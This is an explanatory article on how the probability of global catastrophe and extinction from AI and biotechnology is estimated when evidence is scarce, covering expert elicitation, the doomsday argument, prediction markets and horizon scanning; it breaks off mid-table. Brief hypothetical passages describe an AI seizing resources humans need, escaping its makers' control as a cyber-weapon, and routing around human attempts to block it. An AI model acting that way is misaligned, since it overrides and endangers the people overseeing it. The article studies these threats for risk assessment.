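# Extreme technological risks from AI and biotechnology: how they are assessed when little scientific study exists

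## What extreme technological risks are and why evidence about them is scarce

Extreme technological risk is the risk that a technology causes a global catastrophe or human extinction. Nuclear weapons were the first technology that could plausibly have done either. Scientists who worry about such risks now also name biotechnology, which includes the deliberate redesign of living things, and artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has shown that either has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, so anyone estimating the risk lacks the record of past cases that an insurer or an epidemiologist would start from.

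### Definitions and numerical limits

Researchers disagree about how bad an event has to be to count as a global catastrophe. In their written evidence to a House of Lords committee (*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*), Avin, Sundaram and colleagues gave two thresholds in use, one of more than 10 million deaths and the other of the death of 10% or more of humanity (about 800 million people today). *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) cites one definition that starts at the death of a quarter of the human population and another, from a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, that starts somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. But *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) gives the same book's threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, so the figure of 10,000 probably deserves little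 weight.

Baum and Barrett call these limits arbitrary. They prefer to define a global catastrophe without a number, as an event that overwhelms the resilience of human society as a whole and leaves it in a much worse state.

The threshold for a global catastrophe determines how much history there is to learn from. Avin and colleagues count the Black Death as a global catastrophe but write that nothing so extreme has happened in living memory. That is true if the threshold is 10% of humanity, but not if it is 10 million deaths, since the Second World War killed several times as many.

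Existential risk is a narrower and worse category. It is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow a test. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Either outcome might be about as bad as extinction.

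The word "permanent" makes one of the definitions that Greaves considers hard to apply. People living just after such a takeover could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because they could not be sure that the regime would last. Avin and colleagues point out that an existential catastrophe is also unprecedented in human history by definition, since it allows no meaningful recovery.

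Baum gives the general definition of risk as probability times magnitude, which explains why people argue so hard over the probability. If an event that would kill all eight billion people had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be eight million deaths a year, which would put it among the leading causes of death in the world. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be eight thousand deaths a year.

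### Two scenarios

For biotechnology, suppose scientists alter an influenza virus to spread more easily between people because they want to know which natural strains to watch for. A laboratory worker catches it without noticing and goes home. Nobody outside has immunity, and the virus crosses several borders before doctors recognise it as new.

Someone could also cause such a disaster deliberately. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a 2014 policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, singled out a pathogen that combines high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. Each of these traits occurs in nature, and a designer could try to combine them in one organism.

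The AI scenario usually starts from a harmless goal. A company tells a very capable system to raise the output of its furniture factory. The system works out that it can raise output enormously by taking control of resources people need to survive, and by then nobody can stop it. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, uses furniture to argue that such a machine could be dangerous without being good at philosophy or hating anyone. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the research centre he helped to found, he also compares humanity's possible position with that of gorillas. Humans bear gorillas no particular ill will, but they run the environment to suit themselves.

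These are stories, and a story can be coherent at every step and still be very unlikely.

### The Cambridge centre and its project

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn told him that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Price adds that Tallinn is not always so pessimistic, and that Price himself had not seen a strong case for such pessimism. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew the astronomer Martin Rees, who had been warning for years about threats from human technology, especially biotechnology. Price brought Tallinn and Rees together, and in 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

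The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was for some time mostly a website and a list of eminent advisers. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, found a network of people that had no physical home but had funding for three postdoctoral researchers, who were due to start that summer. Price told her that the founders had picked very well-respected advisers to counter any "perception of flakiness". He had worried from the start that serious scientists would avoid risks that sound like science fiction, and that nobody would then find out whether those risks were serious.

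The early posts belonged to a two-year project called "Towards a science of extreme technological risk". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised one of them in *Postdoctoral researcher*, where it described its targets as under-studied risks that might cause a global catastrophe "even if only with low probability". A larger project followed, with Price as director. The funder's grant record, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, lists an award of $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018. The project's stated premise was that extreme technological risks are hard to assess because they "have received little serious scientific attention". Price told Hebden that he wanted to write a manual. The plan was to start from a rough model of what studying and managing such risks would require, put parts of it into practice, and correct it based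 on what worked.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015) advertised for researchers on three subprojects. One dealt with evaluation, including the limits of cost-benefit analysis and the difficulty of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Another would explore the hypothesis that the culture of science is in some ways badly suited to managing extreme risks over the long term. The third would examine how to encourage responsibility among people who build new technologies without discouraging them from building. By 2018 the project also included horizon scanning, a systematic search for emerging threats before anyone has studied them well, and *We're hiring!* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2018) advertised a research post in this area. The project's publications included a review of methods used to quantify existential hazards.

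Neglect only partly explains why evidence about these risks is scarce. It is the one cause that research funding can fix, so grant proposals naturally lead with it. Several other causes would remain however much funding was available. To see why, it helps to be clear about what a probability means in this setting.

### Two notions of probability

Tallinn's remark in the taxi compared two different kinds of probability. His chance of dying of heart disease is a frequency, which statisticians calculate by dividing the number of men his age who died of it by the total number of men that age. No such count exists for his chance of dying in an AI accident. That chance is a subjective probability, or degree of belief, which measures how strongly he expected the event given what he knew. One way to interpret such a number is through betting. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is one third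 should regard odds of two to one against it as fair.

Both kinds of number follow the same arithmetic, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in how anyone could find out that they are wrong. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes President Kennedy, who said after the Cuban missile crisis that the odds of a nuclear holocaust had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". The probability of avoiding one was two thirds on Kennedy's lower figure, and almost 1 if the odds of war were one in a thousand, as a sceptic might have said. The fact that no war happened therefore favours the sceptic's estimate by a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1 (2 to 1 on Kennedy's higher figure). That is very little evidence for choosing between estimates that differ several hundredfold, and the crisis cannot be rerun to get more.

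A degree of belief can still be well supported when there are no past cases. Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists suspected that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Baum and Barrett recount that the physicists studied the question and concluded that known physics made ignition very unlikely. In place of past cases, they could use a theory that experiments had already tested in other settings. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a novel pathogen would spread through a frightened population, or of what a machine more capable than its makers would do.

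### Randomness and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from chance in the event itself or from the observer's lack of knowledge about it. If you know a coin is fair, the probability of heads is one half. If a coin is bent, you have never seen it tossed, and you consider every possible bias equally likely, your probability of heads on the first toss is also one half. After a first toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss stays at one half for the fair coin but rises to two thirds for the bent one, because you have learned something about its bias. The probability of two heads in a row is therefore one in four for the fair coin and one in three for the bent one.

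Risk analysts call uncertainty like that about the bent coin epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Learning more would reduce it, whereas further study would not improve a forecast of the fair coin.

Most of the uncertainty about extreme technological risks seems to be epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. In 2015, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of the Cambridge centre, told Hebden that some leading developers expected AI of human ability within 30 or 40 years, while others expected it to take as long as 300. Chance events will no doubt affect the date, but a gap that large reflects different guesses about how hard the problem is, and at least one group had to be badly wrong. Averaging their answers would produce what looks like a forecast but hide the disagreement.

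### Why the evidence is scarce

Natural hazards leave a record. In interviews for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh cited the asteroid impact of 65 million years ago and a volcanic eruption about 70,000 years ago that came close to wiping out humanity. Such events are rare, and the record is long enough to help estimate how likely they are. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* years, and each year carries the same independent chance, one can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below 3/*n*. For 100,000 years without a given disaster, the ceiling is 0.003% a year. Genetic engineering is about fifty years old, which gives a ceiling of 6% a year, so high that it rules out almost no one's estimate of the risk. Even these ceilings may be too low, because only survivors can examine the record.

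Engineers who lack data on failures usually produce it by testing, for example by crashing cars into walls or running engines until they fail. Researchers can test parts of the chain of events behind an extreme risk, such as how a virus behaves in an animal, but they cannot run the whole chain to see how often it ends in disaster. They also cannot rely on learning from real accidents, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk with the University of Cambridge* (2021), because humanity might not recover from some mistakes. The remaining evidence comes from near misses, events that could have become catastrophes but did not. Several occurred during the Cold War, including one in which a flock of geese looked like incoming missiles, but how close any of them came to catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

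The technology also changes while people study it, so a careful measurement can be out of date by the time others have checked it. Six years passed between Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima. When the Future of Humanity Institute wrote about AI in 2014, its examples of existing systems were chess programs, stock-trading algorithms and IBM's Watson, and nobody would now assess the danger of AI from those. Society changes too, and Avin and colleagues stress that the risk a hazard poses depends on the society it strikes. An earthquake threatens people mainly where they have built buildings that can collapse, and the danger from a new pathogen depends on air travel, hospitals and whether people believe health officials. Data from one decade may therefore apply poorly to the next even when the technology has not changed.

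Assessing these risks is also difficult because people read the assessments and act on them, a problem that does not arise in the study of asteroids. If a warning leads people to take precautions and nothing bad happens, the record looks the same as if the warning had been a false alarm. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study of the centre's influence, describes a possible example of people acting on a warning. In 2018 the centre and its partners published a report on malicious uses of AI, which recommended more caution in publishing research. In early 2019 the AI company OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, in line with that advice. The university wrote the case study to show what its research had achieved, so it may overstate the report's influence.

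Two papers from the Templeton project discuss a one-person version of this puzzle, which is whether someone can hold a meaningful degree of belief that she will do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. Some philosophers argue that she can't, because deliberating about an action prevents her from predicting it. A society is in a similar position when it asks how likely it is to destroy itself while it is still deciding what to build.

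People who work on these risks have responded to the shortage of evidence in four main ways. Some want to keep estimating probabilities and develop better methods for doing so. Others, many of them at the Cambridge centre, prefer to map the systems whose failure could spread around the world and scan regularly for new threats. Critics who question both the probabilities and their authority want to keep them out of policy altogether. Some risk analysts accept likelihoods but want each one to include a separate statement of how little is known.

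## The case for estimating probabilities with better methods

Governments and research funders have limited money, so they must decide whether the next grant should go to preventing pandemics or to making AI safer. They also have to weigh one risk against another. An experiment on a modified influenza virus might help to prevent a natural pandemic or might start one, and a funder needs some idea of how likely each is. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that such choices require numbers. Futurists sometimes prefer to describe possible futures without estimating how probable each one is. Beard, Rowe and Fox see some use in that, but they think people who want to reduce the risks have to go further. They accept that the evidence is poor, but they object that researchers often produce numbers carelessly when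 better methods are available, some of which require almost no extra resources.

How accurate a probability estimate has to be depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish three purposes in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, an early version of the review paid for by the Templeton grant. An insurer or a cost-benefit analyst who wants a prediction needs an accurate probability. A funder setting priorities may only need to know which of two disasters is more likely. People who want to coordinate their work need a figure that enough of them accept, and an upper limit may do.

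Problems arise when people use an estimate for a purpose it wasn't made for. In his 2006 review of climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern used a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. He used it to set a discount rate, which determines how much less an economic analysis counts future welfare than present welfare. Rowe and Beard interpret him as choosing the highest rate he thought he could justify, rather than trying to measure the risk of extinction.

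Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the risk of nuclear war has a similar problem. He counted three episodes in 50 years that could have led to something like the Cuban missile crisis, or 0.06 a year. He put the chance that such an episode becomes a full crisis at one in three. He then put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war, at 10% to 50% each. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk of 0.02% to 0.5%. But Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, apparently because he did not want to seem alarmist. Leaving them out might be a sensible way to win support for further study, but it makes the estimate a bad input for a cost-benefit analysis.

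### Ratings of ten methods

Beard and colleagues collected published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They give the total as 67 claims in one place and 66 sources in another. Their notes use the number 4 for two different works, which may explain the difference. Five of the entries come from one informal survey, taken at a 2008 conference in Oxford, because the participants judged several hazards.

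They found that 45% of the sources, or about 30, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. This group included every source on AI, but the notes list only four of those. The review describes the field as of about 2019, before most of the recent work on AI risk, even though it was reissued as a book chapter in 2024.

The authors rated ten methods on four criteria:

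- Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, including evidence from different disciplines and evidence that arrives later.
- Uncertainty covers whether assessors can say how unsure they are, and whether the method helps them to notice their biases.
- Accessibility is whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
- Utility is whether the results are credible and help people to choose policies.

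The scale runs from very low to high. An asterisk marks a rating in which the authors had less confidence.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
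| Bayesian networks (linked causes with conditional probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Averages that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
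| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

No method does well on everything. Beard and colleagues judge Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and structured expert elicitation the best overall, though all three are hard to use. When they wrote, researchers had adapted large-scale models to pandemics, climate change and asteroids but not to AI, and nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to an existential risk. For AI, that left structured elicitation, in which experts give their judgements through a fixed procedure meant to reduce bias. Beard and colleagues recommend it for AI in particular because the existing surveys had so little structure.

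The ratings are expert opinion, and they were not very stable. In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation from past data high for rigour, but the later review rated it low. They also rated a single expert's opinion high for its ability to handle uncertainty, and the later review rated it very low. This second change is partly due to a change in the criterion, which in 2018 gave a method credit for producing a usable answer when uncertainty was great. An expert can always give an answer. Even so, two people who worked on both sets of ratings moved a method from the top of the scale to the bottom within two years, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

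### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument produces a probability of human extinction without evidence about particular dangers. Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed versions of it. These versions assume that people alive today have no special place in human history, so we can treat our position as a random draw from the whole.

Gott's version treats the present as a random moment in human history. There is then a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5% of that history, in which case the future is at most 0.025/0.975, or 1/39, as long as the past. If humanity is 200,000 years old, this gives a 2.5% chance that it will end within about 5,100 years. If the past has lasted *T* years, the chance of ending within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). For the next century, this is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%.

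Other versions use the number of births instead of elapsed time. If about 100 billion humans have been born so far, and someone alive today is a random draw from everyone who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that at least 5% of all humans have already been born, and therefore that the total will not exceed 2 trillion. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 1.9 trillion would take less than 15,000 years. In Gott's version, the limit at the same 95% confidence is another 3.8 million years. The limits differ so much because births are much more frequent now than they were for most of history.

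The argument can also work as an update to existing beliefs. One hypothesis might be that 200 billion people will ever live, and another that 200 trillion will. A random person is a thousand times more likely to be the 100 billionth human under the first hypothesis, because the larger total has a thousand times as many positions. By this reasoning, someone who gave the smaller total a 1% chance and the larger one 99% should now give the smaller total about 91%. This result depends heavily on which totals you compare.

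Beard and colleagues report published results that range from Gott's figure to a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. The 20% estimate comes from a 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson and is 400 times what Gott's formula gives for a century. They attribute the range to the version of the argument used, to assumptions about the length of human history or the number of humans who will ever live, and to whether the risk is even over time or comes in peaks. An assessor could show how much these choices affect the result by repeating the calculation under different assumptions, but few do.

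The weakest step is treating ourselves as randomly chosen humans. We know that we live soon after the invention of nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and a randomly chosen human would not know that. It is also unclear who should count as human, for instance whether to include earlier human species or distant descendants very different from us.

Beard and colleagues still see a use for the argument as a source of prior probabilities, the beliefs people hold before they look at specific evidence. In most sciences the prior matters little because evidence soon outweighs it. There is so little evidence about extinction that the prior strongly affects the final estimate, so even a modest improvement would be valuable. But this also makes a bad prior more harmful. If one person starts at 0.05% and another at 20%, the evidence now available is unlikely to bring their estimates close together.

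### Expert judgement

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, argue that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method. Many came from what they call holistic assessment, in which an expert considers everything they know and gives a figure. Martin Rees, one of the Cambridge centre's founders, wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Readers cannot tell from that figure which dangers contributed most to it, or how much he should revise it if one of them turned out to be small.

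One remedy is to divide the risk into separate threats and judge each one. Another is to imagine particular ways humanity could die out and estimate what share of possible futures they represent. Tonn and Stiefel also consider evidential reasoning, in which assessors judge what each piece of evidence contributes on its own, setting aside their prior beliefs.

Evidential reasoning uses imprecise probabilities, which need not add up to 100%. In an example from Beard and colleagues, someone considers how well humans adapt to changes in their environment and decides that this supports a 30% probability that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it will not. The other 60% stays unassigned because this evidence is inconclusive.

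Suppose a second piece of evidence, perhaps about the spread of dangerous weapons, supports 10% for survival and 30% for extinction. Dempster's rule is a common way to combine the two. You multiply every share from the first by every share from the second, discard the pairs that contradict each other, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. The contradictory pairs come to 10% (0.3 × 0.3 plus 0.1 × 0.1). After rescaling, survival has 30%, extinction has 30%, and 40% remains unassigned, so the probability of extinction could be from 30% to 70%.

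That range is wide, but a critic can see where it came from and replace one judgement without redoing the others. But the rule assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. If both rest on the same few historical cases, combining them overstates how much the assessor knows.

In the literature they reviewed, Beard and colleagues found no case where any of these techniques had been used well, although the techniques involve little more than writing down one's assumptions and reasoning. They cite evidence that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they should be, but few of the people who published estimates reported any such training. Beard and colleagues suspect that concern for reputation is the main reason. An expert who admits uncertainty may seem less credible, and one who explains their reasoning gives others a chance to find mistakes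 in it.

Weak estimates can therefore circulate for years. The organisers of the 2008 Oxford survey warned readers to take its results "with a grain of salt", yet Rowe and Beard found that a 2015 report on global risks used the survey as its only source for the probability of unknown future dangers. Several authors cite a 2006 working paper in which the statistician Robert Pisani based an estimate of existential risk on the apparent absence of alien civilisations. Pisani never published the paper, and Beard and colleagues could not find a copy online.

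An unpublished study by David Manheim suggests that more careful questioning can change experts' judgements about extreme risks. He asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people. At first they tended to reject the idea. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had the specialists work out what properties such a disease would need. By the end they had reached a reasonable degree of agreement, and only one still thought it impossible, because public health measures would always stop the disease in time. None would let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such an event could damage their reputations.

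Manheim got reasons from people who had at first flatly refused, which seems like a gain. Whether their final estimates were more accurate is less clear, because an interviewer who argues with experts until they abandon an answer of zero may also be leading them towards his own view.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 5 cents, traders are treating the event as about 5% likely. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so traders have a reason to be accurate. Beard and colleagues note that such markets have a good record on some very uncertain questions, including whether physicists at CERN would find the Higgs boson.

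Selfish traders have no incentive to buy a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct, because nobody would be left to collect. A seller would keep the money if humanity survived and would never have to pay if it went extinct. The contract's price should therefore fall to almost nothing, however great the danger is.

The forecasting site Metaculus, where users earn points instead of money, asked whether humans would go extinct by 2100. In February 2018 the median answer from 96 participants was 1%, according to Rowe and Beard. Points would be useless to users if humans went extinct, so Metaculus could only ask them to answer in good faith.

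The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading something that would be valuable in a catastrophe, such as places in a survival shelter. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested betting on near misses, such as whether a large asteroid will pass closer to the Earth than the Moon is. Such a bet can pay out, and astronomers know roughly how near passes relate to impacts. Rowe and Beard think this works less well for new kinds of danger, where no such pattern is known. Even if a market could predict the number of laboratory accidents very accurately, someone would still have to guess how many accidents there are for each pandemic.

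Markets have trouble with distant questions even when traders expect to live to see them settled. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth only about 5 or 6 cents today, so few people would tie up money for that long to correct a small error in the price. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that markets are fairly accurate on questions that will be settled soon and noticeably biased on more distant ones. They suggest that a philanthropist could compensate traders for inflation and lost interest.

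### Whether to combine the methods

Tonn and Stiefel compared seven methods on nine criteria, including the effort required, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. They recommended combining the methods by having a panel of experts review all the results and then give its own holistic judgement.

Beard and colleagues endorse most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations but not this one. They think a panel would blend quite different ways of thinking into one and might add biases of its own, and that the extra work would discourage researchers from starting. Rowe and Beard add that experts who see all the results together may apply a finding in a setting where it does not hold. Beard and colleagues want researchers to choose methods that suit the hazard, their resources and how they intend to use the result.

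This is sensible advice for studying one hazard, but the reason for wanting numbers is to compare hazards, as a funder choosing between pandemics and AI must do. If one estimate comes from an epidemic model and the other from a survey, part of the difference between them will come from the methods. Someone then has to decide how much to allow for that, which is close to the job Tonn and Stiefel wanted to give their panel.

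### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) welcomed the review but thought that it needed to say more about severity. As he explains in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, any definition of existential catastrophe sets a minimum level of harm, and the probability of catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds that level. When several events could do so, and the chances are small, the total is roughly a sum over the events:

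P(catastrophe) = sum of P(event) × P(severity exceeds the threshold, given the event)

The following figures are invented to show how this works.

| Event | Chance this century | Chance that it kills a tenth of humanity, if it happens | Chance that it causes extinction, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 40% | 0.1% |

If the threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, the pandemic contributes 1% and nuclear war 4%, for a total of 5%. If the threshold is extinction, the pandemic contributes 0.1% and nuclear war 0.01%, for a total of 0.11%. The total falls by a factor of about 45, and the order of the two risks reverses. Two funders who agree on every figure in the table could therefore have different priorities. One who wanted to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions would put nuclear war first, while one who cared only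 about extinction would put the pandemic first.

The sum double-counts centuries in which both disasters happen, but this hardly matters when the probabilities are this small. It would matter more if a war made a pandemic more likely or left people less able to survive one.

Many published estimates cover only part of the formula. A 2013 study by Anthony Barrett, Baum and a colleague gave a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year for the probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their estimate doesn't cover how many people the war would kill. Rowe and Beard worry that officials will see such a wide range and conclude that they can ignore the risk, when an upper end of 7% a year is a good reason to give it more attention. Beard and colleagues had limited their review to the probability of threats, and warned that the severity of the events varied between estimates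 or was only vaguely defined.

Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality tended to be the hardest to use. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) accepts that there is a trade-off, but replies that researchers could easily improve on both counts. The paper's own ratings partly support this. Giving some experts more weight than others was harder than a plain survey and scored no better on any criterion, so more effort does not always produce better quality. Assessors can also make their work more rigorous with very little effort by writing down their reasoning.

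The authors' reply also points out that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be used to describe an outcome or to judge it. This matters for Baum's formula because the choice of threshold then depends partly on what is worth preserving, a question that better data would not settle.

Baum also argues that a probability matters only when it could change a decision. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however large or small the risk is. He adds that the people who make the important decisions often do so without numbers, and may learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the estimate itself. Beard and colleagues agree that the context of a claim affects what kind of claim is appropriate. But most precautions do have a downside. A funder who turns down the influenza experiment gives up whatever researchers might have learned from it about natural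 pandemics, and whether preventing the risk is worth that loss depends on how likely the virus is to escape.

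## The case for mapping vulnerabilities and scanning for new threats

The harm from a hazard depends on the society it strikes, so a funder deciding on the influenza experiment needs to know more than how likely the virus is to escape. In the Cambridge centre's evidence to the House of Lords, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues call it "dangerously simplistic" to focus on individual hazards. They would start by asking which systems people depend on, how damage to those systems could spread around the world and cause a catastrophe, and why nobody would stop it.

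A probability for a single hazard can mislead because hazards interact. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic and a severe food crisis each have a 10% chance in a given decade, and that people could cope with either one but not both. Someone who assesses them separately and multiplies the probabilities would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. But a pandemic keeps farm workers and lorry drivers at home. If half of all pandemics caused a food crisis, the chance of catastrophe would be 5%.

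Avin, Sundaram and their Cambridge colleagues apply the same reasoning to climate change. They think it is more useful to ask how heat stress and sea-level rise would each combine with food shortages, international conflict and future attempts to engineer the climate than to debate whether either could be an extreme risk by itself.

### The three-part classification

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads, and the failure to prevent or limit it.

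A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. One classification divides these systems into seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Human survival depends directly on the lower-level systems, since nobody lives long without working cells and organs. Higher-level systems such as farming and health care sustain the present population of eight billion, though a smaller number of people could survive without modern agriculture.

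A local disaster, such as a crop failure, becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the damage. Winds and ocean currents can do this, and human networks such as air travel and the internet can do it faster. Damage can also spread through replicators, which make copies of themselves and include viruses, computer worms and even ideas. These mechanisms often work together, as when an airline passenger carries a virus.

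Prevention fails at four levels: individuals, relations between individuals, institutions, and the international system. Individuals and institutions tend to think short-term, and political conflicts stop governments from sharing the cost of precautions. Avin and colleagues also cite the Fukushima nuclear accident. The Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it, and officials moved between the regulator and the companies.

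### A virus and an AI system in the classification

The modified influenza virus first damages an anatomical critical system, the lungs of the people it infects. If enough people fall ill at once, hospitals fail too, and then perhaps food distribution and electricity. The virus is a replicator that spreads through the air and the transport network. The human and institutional failures might begin with a worker who misjudges a risk and a laboratory with too few staff. They might also include a funder who rewards quick results and governments that neither monitor such laboratories nor enforce their own rules.

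A pandemic could begin with a laboratory accident, or because a country spent too little on watching for disease in animals. Avin and colleagues point out that policymakers need to distinguish between these cases. Both could affect the same critical systems and spread in the same way, but better laboratory staffing would prevent only the accident.

The 2018 paper includes weaponised AI among its example scenarios, but it says more about cyber attacks in general. For example, a government might build an AI system to find and exploit flaws in industrial software, then lose control of it. The critical systems are sociotechnological, such as power, water and hospitals. A cyber attack can move between them at the speed of digital communication, and faster still if the software copies itself like a worm. Most deaths would probably be indirect, from weeks without clean water or medicine. The failures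 might include operators connecting equipment to the internet unnecessarily, and a government rushing the system into use for fear that a rival will do so first. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues advise assessors to look for this kind of competitive pressure around a new technology.

The classification fits Price's furniture factory less well than it fits a virus, which spreads by routes that biologists can trace and sometimes block. An AI system capable of planning might find another route when people blocked the first, and it could threaten almost any system that uses resources it could take. An assessor would have to predict the AI's strategy to say which system would fail first.

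Both worked examples put hospitals at risk, and the classification is useful because it reveals such overlaps. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have very different causes, but each could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. A way to produce food without sunlight would help after all three, so it may deserve more attention than it would get from people who study only one. In 2018 Avin and colleagues also wanted more work on how societies would function if a pandemic restricted human contact, a problem most governments faced two years later.

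The classification can also show which experts to consult. For a laboratory accident, these would include specialists in management and law as well as virologists. Avin and colleagues proposed that experts on each system write short evidence summaries for a shared repository, with editors to keep the language consistent.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has built a machine-assisted bibliography that does part of this job. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes how volunteers and software work together to find relevant publications. The centre (2020) reports that 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months. Because a bibliography helps only with dangers that somebody has already written about, the centre also asks experts what newer ones they have noticed.

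### How Delphi and IDEA work

When experts give their views in a group, the senior or talkative ones tend to sway the rest. The Delphi technique reduces this problem by collecting judgements anonymously. Each expert first answers alone. The organisers then share the answers and reasons without names, and each expert can revise privately. The organisers may repeat this process several times.

Kemp, Adam and colleagues, in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used a more recent version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It has four steps:

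1. Participants investigate the question and give a first answer privately.
2. They discuss the evidence and clear up any ambiguous terms, but nobody asks them to reach a consensus.
3. They give a second answer, again privately.
4. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

Kemp and colleagues cite early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets, and a review of a long-term Delphi exercise on health care that found 14 of 18 predictions accurate. Critics have complained since the 1970s that Delphi makes opinions look more precise than they are. The favourable evidence also comes mostly from forecasts that could later be checked, whereas horizon scans are meant to identify developments that deserve attention. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, the report of the centre's first scan in 2017, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues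 say only that they believe the benefits carry over to horizon scanning.

### Two scans of biological engineering

For the 2017 scan, 27 participants from Britain and the United States each submitted two to five issues. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 70. Participants scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and likely effect on society over roughly the next 20 years. They also noted whether they had heard of it before.

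Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted every score to a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average score) / (standard deviation of that person's scores)

If one participant's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, a score of 800 becomes a z-score of 1.5. For a participant whose scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, a score of 775 gives the same result. The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and kept 34, including two that participants had rescued from elimination. Two or three people, generally not experts on the topic, investigated each issue before a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, where the group discussed all 34 and scored them again.

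The 2020 scan followed much the same procedure with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new. They began with 83 issues and discussed 41 at a workshop in October 2019. At least two people acted as "cynics" for each issue and researched it in more depth. Whoever had proposed an issue had to stay silent until three others had spoken. The organisers also secretly appointed devil's advocates, two to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop.

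Each scan ended with 20 issues, which the organisers grouped by when they expected them to matter most.

| Expected to matter | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
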